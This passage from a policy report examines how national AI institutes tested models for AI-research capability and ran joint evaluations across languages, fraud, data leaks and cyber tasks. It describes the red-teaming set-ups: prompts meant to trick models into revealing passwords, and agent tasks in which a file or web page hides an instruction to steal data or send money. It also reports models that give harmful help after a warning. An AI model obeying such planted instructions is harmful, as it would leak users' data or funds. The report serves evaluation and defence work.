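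UK AISI used its own set of agent tasks, grouped into families of similar problems. Just over half of the families came from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Many have little to do with AI research, such as fixing a faulty Linux server or answering questions by browsing the web. Two families deal with machine learning. In one, the agent must repair a training run that produces much worse results than it should, which takes an expert one to two hours. In the other, it must write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large dataset, which takes about six hours.

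| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November report | Same model, December report | o1, December report |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, average attempt | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| MLAgentBench, best of ten attempts | Not run | 73% | 81% |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| UK AISI, machine learning | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | Not stated | 57% |

OpenAI's o1 tied with Claude on average across the American tasks but was 17 points behind on the British software tasks. When only the best of ten attempts counted, o1 came out ahead on the American tasks, though within the margin of error. Which model did better therefore depended on the test and the number of attempts.

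Claude's score on MLAgentBench fell from 57% to 49% in a month, but US AISI had changed the rules. In the first exercise, an attempt could last up to 10 hours, and most finished within four. In the second, the agent could send more messages but had only two hours of running time for its tools. US AISI described nine tasks in both reports, but its December table omits results for one of them, predicting house prices. On the other eight, the upgraded Claude fell from 58% to 49%, and the June version from 44% to 30%. The shorter time limit is a plausible cause. A government that compared Claude's November score with o1's December score would have seen Claude nine points ahead, a lead that disappeared when both were tested under the same rules.

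The machine-learning score is based on three British tasks, which o1 attempted ten times each, succeeding once in 30 attempts. All ten attempts at the task of removing duplicates failed, and the institutes' table gives its success rate as 0%, plus or minus 0%. Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual formula gives an error of zero when every result is the same, which wrongly suggests certainty. Ten failures on one task are too few to estimate precisely how well a model does machine-learning research.

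UK AISI's staff read through what Claude had done on that task. It tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it did not test its programs on a small part of the data or measure which steps were slow. According to US AISI and UK AISI, it often went straight to a solution that might work, without first running experiments to collect information. Research takes more than writing code, so this observation came closer than any of the percentages to identifying the skill that was missing.

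### What a finding on automated AI research would need

Both sets of tasks measure pieces of engineering. Someone else has chosen the problem, the agent usually knows how the testers will score the result, and the work takes a human expert minutes or hours. A model could complete every task perfectly without making a company's research much faster, if experiments had to wait for scarce chips or people had to check every result. A model with middling scores could also speed up research a lot, since engineers can use it all day and correct its mistakes. A government would need evidence about the research itself to say that AI research is being automated.

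Researchers have since built better tests of individual research skills. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results, separately from how well it codes. The model under test describes each experiment, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. Each run has up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training language models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance.

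They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model reaches it in 10, the multiplier is 2. o1 scores 0.07, which means the experts needed about 7% of its computing budget to match its final result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scores 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

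o1 thus made about half of the best human improvement on MLAgentBench and was roughly one-fourteenth as efficient as an expert on TasteVal. The two figures do not contradict each other, because they measure different things on different tasks. But an official who saw only one of them would form a very different impression of the model from an official who saw only the other.

The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the quality of the final result, and not the computing it took, they found a doubling every 14.6 months and no acceleration. They also put the faster rate into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation.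 Two governments could accept every number in the study and still disagree about how urgent the matter is if they favoured different measures.

TasteVal leaves out much of real research. Its tasks need only one chip, and the tested model gets quick and reliable scores, while researchers at a leading company often have to invent their own measure of success. On four tasks where the scoring method was withheld, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or luck. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

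Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature, so producing one in 40 hours of chip time may have been too difficult. The comparison omits some factors that would favour the models. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, and a company could spend the difference on more attempts or more reasoning.

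TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to this with a benchmark called TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. However, human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only about 77% of the time, and the benchmark doesn't require anyone to carry out the proposals to see which would have worked. A government could use such a test to find out whether a model shares experts' preferences, but it would have to follow the research through to learn whether the model's choices lead to discoveries.

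The American and British institutes do not appear to have tested AI research ability together again. UK AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no joint test of it after the o1 report. Its 2026 test with CAISI, on Kimi K3, covered cyber capabilities. The institutes may have done unpublished work.

UK AISI has continued testing on its own. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included simplified AI research tasks among its tests of models' ability to work autonomously. UK AISI found that the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. This is good evidence that models have become better at engineering, but governments cannot learn from it, or from the 2024 tests, how much faster any company's research now goes.

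A joint finding would have to combine tests of the model with evidence from inside the developer. For the tests, the institutes could use private tasks like those in TasteVal, with an expert baseline and at least some problems that have no ready-made score. They would first have to agree on the tasks, the computing budget, the model that writes the code and the skill of the human experts, since, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a multiplier depends on all four. If the American and British testers chose different coding models, they could get different multipliers for the model being tested, and readers would again have two results that point different ways, as with o1.

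Evidence from inside the company would have to compare the speed of its research with and without the model. Inspectors could compare how long similar projects took before and after staff began to use the model. This comparison can mislead because the company may have hired more people or bought more chips in the same period. A better design would give the newest model to randomly chosen teams and have the others keep using the previous one. The institutes could also ask how much computing power the company needs to train a model to a fixed standard, and whether that amount is falling faster than before. Another useful figure is the share of experiments that models choose, run and interpret without a person deciding. A high share would be evidence of automation, but it would not prove that progress had become faster.

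The governments would also need to agree in advance on what counts as automation. A company whose research goes 20% faster has a useful tool, but it is a much more important change if research goes five times as fast and staff mostly approve what the models propose. The institutes could set the threshold anywhere between these two cases.

For this work, the institutes would need a developer's project records, its computing logs and perhaps its cooperation in an experiment on its own staff, as well as the access to an unreleased model that the 2024 agreements provided. The records and logs are among a company's most valuable secrets. If only one institute's contract allowed it to see them, the other could test the model but would have to accept the evidence about the company's research without checking it.

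## The network's three joint exercises, 2024 to 2025

The American and British institutes gave Claude and o1 different tasks, so readers could not tell how much of a gap between the institutes' scores came from the testers. That same autumn, the two institutes joined Singapore's in an exercise that could show this, because all three put the same questions to the same model. The network ran two larger exercises in 2025. In all three exercises, members studied their own methods more than the models. They used models that were already on the market or free to download, and nearly all the tasks came from public benchmarks, so the institutes had little to hide from each other.

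### The same arithmetic, different scores

In October and November 2024, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, and their technical staff met every week to compare notes. GSM8K contains word problems in primary-school arithmetic. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension with questions about a passage. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, so the benchmark also shows whether the model makes things up. MMMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in fourteen languages.

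*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, acknowledges that at least the first two benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models already scored near the maximum. Members used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together, and easy tests are better suited to that. If institutes cannot agree on how well a model does primary-school arithmetic, where every question has one right answer, they will find it much harder to agree on whether it can attack a company's network.

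As they worked, the teams recorded many choices that can change a score, including the version of the benchmark and of the model, the company or hardware that hosts the model, and the numerical precision of its parameters, which operators often round to save memory. The temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are), the permitted length of an answer, the prompts and the scoring rules can also change a score. The teams also used two testing programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They did not measure the effect of each choice separately, so the exercise does not show how much hosting or precision alone would change a score.

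| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's reasoning in different ways, and the teams set different limits on the length of that reasoning. A model gets no credit if it hits the limit before reaching the answer, or if it writes the right number where the program does not check for it.

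Correcting these faults reduced the share of answers that Singapore counted as wrong from 10.1% to 3.8%, so most of the errors in its first result came from the test, not the model. The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, about twice the standard error of the gap if the published margins are standard errors. The network called the results aligned, and for most purposes they were, since no government would treat a model differently because of such a gap.

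This way of reaching agreement can miss a fault that all the programs share. The teams looked for a fault because one score stood out. If all three programs had cut the model's reasoning short in the same way, the scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check.

On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples. Singapore's team added four examples. The American team gave no examples, but it asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark. All three measured the result with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall *R* (how much of the right answer the model gave):

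F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie", two of the model's three words are right, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the right answer are there, so recall is 1. The F1 score is 0.8.

The American institute's score on SQuAD 2.0 was 9.4 points above the British institute's, almost 19 times the standard error of the gap. The gaps of similar size in the o1 report were based on a few tasks and might have arisen by chance, but SQuAD 2.0 has thousands of questions. The gap came from how the institutes had set up the test.

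In this case the institutes had no bug to fix, and they did not settle on one figure. They discussed reporting the full range of scores from different prompting strategies. The right score depends on what a government wants to know. A government that wants to know the most the model can do should prefer the American score, because that team worked hardest on elicitation. A ministry that wants to know how well the model will serve an official who types a simple question may learn more from the British score. Two governments could therefore correctly quote scores almost ten points apart for the same model on the same benchmark.

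Only American results appear for MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American team wrote its worked examples in English even when testing other languages, which may have lowered the model's scores in those languages. Members discussing the results suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer, and the next exercise depended on native speakers.

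### Ten languages and nine graders

The network presented the first results of its second exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and published a full report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the complete account. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They wanted to know whether the models' safeguards held in every language and whether an automated grader could reliably check this.

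The full English test had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members produced more than 6,000 new translations, though some languages got only part of the set.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the grading guide and contributed the analysis of Malay. The other institutes graded the languages their staff knew. Canada graded Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Australia graded Mandarin, while France, Japan, Kenya and Korea each graded their own language. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside research bodies and companies whose experts helped Australia, so a country can contribute without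 employing all the specialists.

Because Singapore ran the models, most of the results cannot show whether two institutes would get the same answers from them. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests in slightly different computing environments. These runs were the closest the exercise came to direct replication, but the report does not compare them side by side with Singapore's.

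Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable, meaning relevant and not helping or encouraging anyone to do harm. Both models were usually a little safer in English, and their average results in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Some individual gaps were larger. In Japan's tests, attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For privacy, the English results were worse, 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

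A third language model graded every answer before the human graders did. Its grades differed from theirs on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

| Language | Disagreement between automated and human graders |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Most often, the model began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the automated grader accepted the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended legal advice. The automated grader passed the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

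A disagreement rate can make an automated grader look better than it is, because most answers are harmless and easy to mark. Japan published a full breakdown for 400 of its prompts. The human graders found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other. The automated grader caught 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30, so it missed 59 of the 111. It never flagged an answer that the humans had accepted. An institute could use such a grader to find some of the bad answers quickly, but not to certify that there were few. For the first model, the share of acceptable answers would have been 90% with the automated grader, compared with 80% with the human graders.

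The true disagreement between human and automated graders may have been larger, because the humans could see the automated verdict and the name of the model. Japan recommended hiding both in future. The published rates also depend on which judgment is compared. French graders agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed more often about whether it amounted to a refusal.

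The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly over several answers, and some changed their minds when they reread the same answer. Cantonese and Farsi had one grader each. On a prompt about disabling copyright protection, the French and English graders read similar answers and reached opposite verdicts, because only one thought the detail was enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth may have come from the graders.

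### When a translated task becomes a different task

Translation is another source of disagreement, because a shared protocol assumes that every institute asks the same question. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds innocent. Another prompt asked the model to translate "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator had changed "Hello" to the Malay "Helo", and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. The Telugu team translated from English versions of prompts first written in Japanese, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

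Differences in national law also changed what some tasks tested. Canada's Cantonese grader judged answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired. A request to reproduce the poem, meant to test whether the model would break the law, was therefore legal. Canada's institute asked the network to take such differences into account when it chose its next tasks. Governments that want to share findings about harmful behaviour would first have to agree on what counts as harm, and differences between their laws prevent this on some subjects.

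The models often answered in a language other than the prompt's. One replied entirely in English to half the Cantonese prompts, and one did so for more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts. A Telugu score therefore partly measures how the model behaves in English after reading Telugu. Sometimes the answer was nonsense, and graders could mark it acceptable because it contained nothing harmful. A model can therefore appear safe in a language it barely understands, and it may become more dangerous as it improves.

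### Agents, fraud and leaked secrets

In the third exercise, members tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cyber testing. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised the results in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026.

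In Singapore's part, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay from the previous list and added Hindi. The report does not name the models it calls A, a larger model with private weights, and B, a smaller open-weight one. Two other models, C and D, graded the agents. Most tasks came from seven public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including scams involving the mobile payment service M-Pesa. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data was at risk.

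In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money. The agent passed if it did not carry out that instruction. Other tasks involved innocent requests that were vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. The agent then had to finish the job safely or ask for clarification.

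Model A passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with an average of 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35%, with an average of 23%. These figures are much lower than those from the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. A low pass rate also did not always mean that an agent was dangerous. In English, for example, agents failed about 30% of the innocent tasks because they could not carry them out. Canada's team found that both agents often resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, probably because they were not capable enough in Farsi to follow them.

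Several institutes also analysed the English results, which allows an unplanned comparison of how they judged the same agents. Japan and Australia each published pass rates for ten groups of English tasks. Converted into numbers of tasks, their figures match in five groups and differ by a single task in another four. In the last group, which tested Model B on 25 innocent requests, Japan counted seven passes and Australia three. Australia attributed many of the failures to tools that had not run properly, and the two teams may have treated such cases differently. Model A's overall English pass rate also varies, from 57.1% in Canada's analysis to 59.5% in Korea's and 60% in France's.

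Some differences between languages were suspiciously large. On the 13 fraud tasks with a hidden instruction, Model A passed all 13 in Swahili, four in English, three in Japanese and one in Mandarin. The model may have behaved differently in each language, but broken tools and different readings of the grading guide are at least as likely to explain the range. Some tasks also differed between languages. Singapore's Hindi translators replaced M-Pesa with an Indian payment service to make the tasks realistic, which made them less comparable with the other versions.

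The automated graders disagreed with human graders more often than in the second exercise. Model C disagreed on about 23% of tasks on average and Model D on about 28%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Agents are harder to grade because the grader has to follow a long series of actions, and an agent may begin a harmful task, stop to ask a question and never finish it. Humans usually failed such an agent, while an automated grader might pass it. Part of the increase may have come from a better procedure, since this time the network kept the automated verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet.

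Japan's tables show how an overall score can mislead. The human graders and Model C, which served as the automated grader, each passed Model A on 88 of the 156 English tasks. But Model C passed it on 61 of the 93 openly harmful requests, where the humans passed it on 46, and on only 10 of the 38 tasks with hidden instructions, where the humans passed it on 25. These differences cancelled out in the total. Two institutes could likewise report the same overall score for a model while disagreeing about which dangers it can handle.

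### Three institutes and two hacking benchmarks

The network had first tried cyber tasks in the second exercise. Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French benchmark, and Japan and Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these tests. It reports that members saved time by agreeing on the prompts beforehand and using Inspect throughout, after using different programs had caused trouble in 2024.

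In the third exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes tested two unnamed open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier hacking benchmark with 79 tasks. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results. The three testing institutes began with a common set-up that allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Each then changed different settings to see how this affected the results.

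The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else. At a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the prompt had no significant overall effect. Removing one of the agents' main tools had no significant overall effect either, because the agents usually worked around its absence, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program.

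Temperature affected the two models differently. As the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because other settings restricted how unusual its choices could be. In the fraud tests, Korea had tried eleven temperatures on Model A and found no significant difference. Institutes that agree to use the same temperature for every model will make their results easier to compare, but may handicap some models.

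Seah and colleagues' analysis shows that Model E got worse at high temperatures, but their list of key findings wrongly attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. The error probably did little harm, since nobody was going to act on the result, but officials usually read the summary. Nine participating institutions had published a joint document that contradicted its own evidence, which shows that involving more institutions does not guarantee more checking, particularly when each team looks after its own part.

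Doubling the token limit to 5 million added almost no successes. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself. A higher limit may still help stronger models.

Repeated attempts were more informative. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. Two institutes that each ran the test once could easily have disagreed about whether a model could do a particular task, even with identical software. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough to estimate the average success rate of such models, but a government that wants to know whether a model can ever do something dangerous has a reason to run more.

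Some tasks were faulty. One told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download from the internet that the test environment did not allow, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues point out that the affected tasks were still solvable, so a stronger model might have completed them, but the published success rates may be too low.

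Analysts found these faults by reading what the agents had done. Comparing scores between institutes would not have revealed them, because each institute would have recorded the same failures.

The cyber strand does not show how closely the three institutes' results agree, although they shared a protocol from the start. The report does not list their baseline scores separately, and the statistical analysis does not account for which institute ran each test. The institutes also changed different settings, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the tester from the effect of the setting.

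### The American absence

The United States led the first exercise with Britain and Singapore but appears less in the published record of the next two. The February 2025 summary of the second exercise mentions American help with the cyber analysis, but the full report does not list the United States as a participant. The United States is also absent from the list for the third, which has Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had prepared, but that version is public, so they could get it without American participation.

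The reports give no reason for the absence. In slides about the exercises, Korea AISI mentions the change of administration in Washington and notes that the network, which the United States had chaired, had no settled leadership between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. The third exercise ran from April to July. The timing suggests a connection, but Korea AISI does not draw one in the slides, and the American institute was being reorganised in the same period.

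The third exercise went ahead without the United States, home to most of the leading developers. It could do so because the members had chosen models and tasks available to all of them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's AI Office as one of the three members that ran the cyber tests, a role the American institute might have been expected to fill.

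### Agreement about scores and agreement about models

The arithmetic test of 2024 is still the best evidence that institutes can reach the same answer. Three teams' results started more than six points apart and finished within two, because each question had a fixed answer and the teams could share everything. This would be much harder with a model that is not yet public, or with tasks that one government keeps secret, because the teams might not be able to exchange the kind of logs they used to explain the difference in 2024.

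A common guide reduced disagreement among graders who had to use judgment, but did not eliminate it. This matters for tests of whether a model can automate AI research, because a program can check whether the model has made software faster, but people have to judge whether it chose a sensible experiment or drew the right conclusion. Institutes would need several graders to mark each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it, before they could tell disagreements about the model from disagreements about standards.

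None of the exercises covered AI research or biological weapons. The two published versions of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' February 2025 summary give different examples of national-security fields where tests must work across languages. The copy on the Japanese institute's site lists cybersecurity, and Singapore's copy adds chemical and biological capabilities and software research and development. The sources do not explain the difference, which may be only an edit, but the added fields are those where governments have the most to lose by sharing their methods.

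The members also avoided judging individual models, which would have tested their agreement most severely. They hid which results belonged to which model in the second exercise and withheld the models' names in the third. They set no threshold for a dangerous result, and the February summary included a warning not to treat the findings as a verdict on whether any system was fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) similarly describes the purpose of the third exercise as improving testing methods, not ranking models.

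This was sensible for a group still learning to work together, and the network later drew on the lessons for its common testing rules. But a capability determination has to name a model, and no member had to endorse a conclusion that could hurt a company at home or embarrass an ally, or decide whether to act on the results. Developers also had no reason to attack them. The exercises therefore show that institutes from several countries can often bring their measurements together when the stakes are low. They provide almost no evidence about whether those governments would accept the same finding when doing so would harm their interests.

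## The network's change of name and its common testing rules, 2025 to 2026

While the network's members were comparing test methods in 2025, some of their governments were changing the institutes' purposes. Britain shifted its institute's focus towards security and crime, and the United States told its own to promote American innovation and standards. In December the network removed "safety" from its name, and in July 2026 it published its first common guidance for testers. Members agreed in detail on how to run a test, but each government still had to interpret the results itself.

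### Institutes with different jobs

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's main concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

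Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said that it had focused on security from the start. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn in British policy. The government's list of risks did become narrower, but it still went beyond crime. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. It also promised to test models from any country and share the research with allies.

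The UK government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. A separate unit would run the partnership, which aimed to improve public services and economic growth. UK AISI tests Anthropic's models, so a foreign government that disliked a favourable result could cite the partnership as a reason to doubt it.

The American changes went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, made CAISI the industry's main contact in the federal government. CAISI would help write voluntary standards and test models for risks to national security. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for hidden backdoors, and follow international competition. It would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help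 ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Brad Carson, the president of an American advocacy group, thought the core mission would continue under a new name (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson was right about the testing, as CAISI reached further agreements with developers in May 2026 to test models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But Carvao's point matters more for shared findings, because an institute that promotes its country's industry will find it harder to persuade others that its judgment of a foreign model is neutral.

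The EU's AI Office must enforce the AI Act, which sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. A finding about a model's capabilities is only advice in Britain and the United States, but the AI Office could use it as evidence against a company. CAISI therefore has a reason to share methods with the AI Office more freely than it shares conclusions. If it endorsed a statement that an American model was dangerous, it might help a foreign regulator act against an American developer, which is close to what the Commerce Department told it to prevent.

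Singapore has focused particularly on the products that businesses build on models, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing them. Kenya has concentrated on local languages and scams. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, its institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks during the joint exercises, but there is no record of it running a model. Common rules are useful to Kenya only if it also gets a say in which dangers to test for and the computing power to run the tests.

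The British and American mandates still overlap on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Neither list of priorities mentions the automation of AI research. The American list limits CAISI's evaluations to "demonstrable risks", a term that covers a model's ability to break into a test network more clearly than its potential to speed up a company's research. British ministers referred to risks from the models themselves, which allows a broader range of evaluations.

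### San Diego and the word "safety"

CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There they confirmed the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. British ministers hoped that better testing would lead the public to trust AI and use it more.

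*Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presented the decision as one of a series of such name changes. The evidence that members dropped the word to keep the United States in is circumstantial, and the official statements do not give this reason. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain had both declined to sign a joint statement there. Axios (2025) linked the British renaming to the new mood in Washington. A month after the summit, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its own research consortium.

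The German Marshall Fund comes closest to giving the political explanation for the new name. It counts continued American membership among the Trump administration's safety policies, and it advises Europeans who want American cooperation to talk about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of "AI safety". It does not claim that the network's members chose the new name for that reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing, makes a broader argument about the renaming of national institutes and AI summits. It attributes each change to a separate cause but sees a common drift away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

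The other explanation is that measurement was always the useful part of the network's work. The British government gave this explanation, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also presents the change as a response to the growing importance of rigorous assessment. The three joint exercises support this account, because members used them to study their own methods. Carson had made a similar argument about Britain's institute in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, saying that its name could change as long as the work went on.

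Some of the network's earlier work did not continue. At its first meeting, in November 2024, NIST announced a joint statement on risk assessments. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* quotes a commitment to work towards a "unified understanding of AI safety risks and mitigation strategies". The network's original tasks also included a common approach to interpreting test results, which the July 2026 guidance leaves out. The two explanations for the focus on measurement are compatible, since measurement was the part of the work that had gone well and the part that an American administration hostile to the word "safety" could support. But along with that word, members gave up the part of the plan most likely to lead to shared determinations.

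Safety soon came back into political favour. By May 2026 Axios was describing a White House pivot towards safety, and that November the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) included the word in its title. According to the declaration, no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing commitments. This understates American involvement. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and worked with UK AISI on a paper about how to analyse test records and on testing Kimi K3 in 2026. The phrase better describes the network's own testing, because *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which appeared in November 2026, still counts only three published exercises.

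### What ten members agreed in February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus from San Diego, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what a test is for before they start and choose a set-up that fits, whether they want to know the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and describe each test separately. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain the scores are. Officials without technical training should be able to understand the main findings. Tests should also take account of different languages and cultures.

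No government had to give anything up to accept these points. CAISI nevertheless presented them in national terms on the same day. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. CAISI said it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement in future discussions.

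An institute can argue for its country's interests and still measure accurately. But sceptics in other governments can quote the sentence against CAISI's findings, especially those about a Chinese model or an American model that competes with a European one. A second institute's name on the finding is then more valuable, provided its government does not share that interest.

Members also listed five questions they had not settled. In July the AI Security Institute reported that three members had each published a paper on one of these questions.

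| Question left open in February 2026 | Member that published a paper by July |
|---|---|
| Should tests start from a risk model, a theory of how the ability could lead to real harm? | None listed |
| What should testers do first when money, time and staff are limited? | France |
| What should testers share, and what should they withhold? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
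| How should testers assess whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore |

France's institute recommends starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change the next step. Tests that need few resources can then show whether a deeper investigation is worthwhile. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related or cyber datasets and methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. Singapore's paper covers realistic test environments for complete systems and ways to combine automated and human grading.

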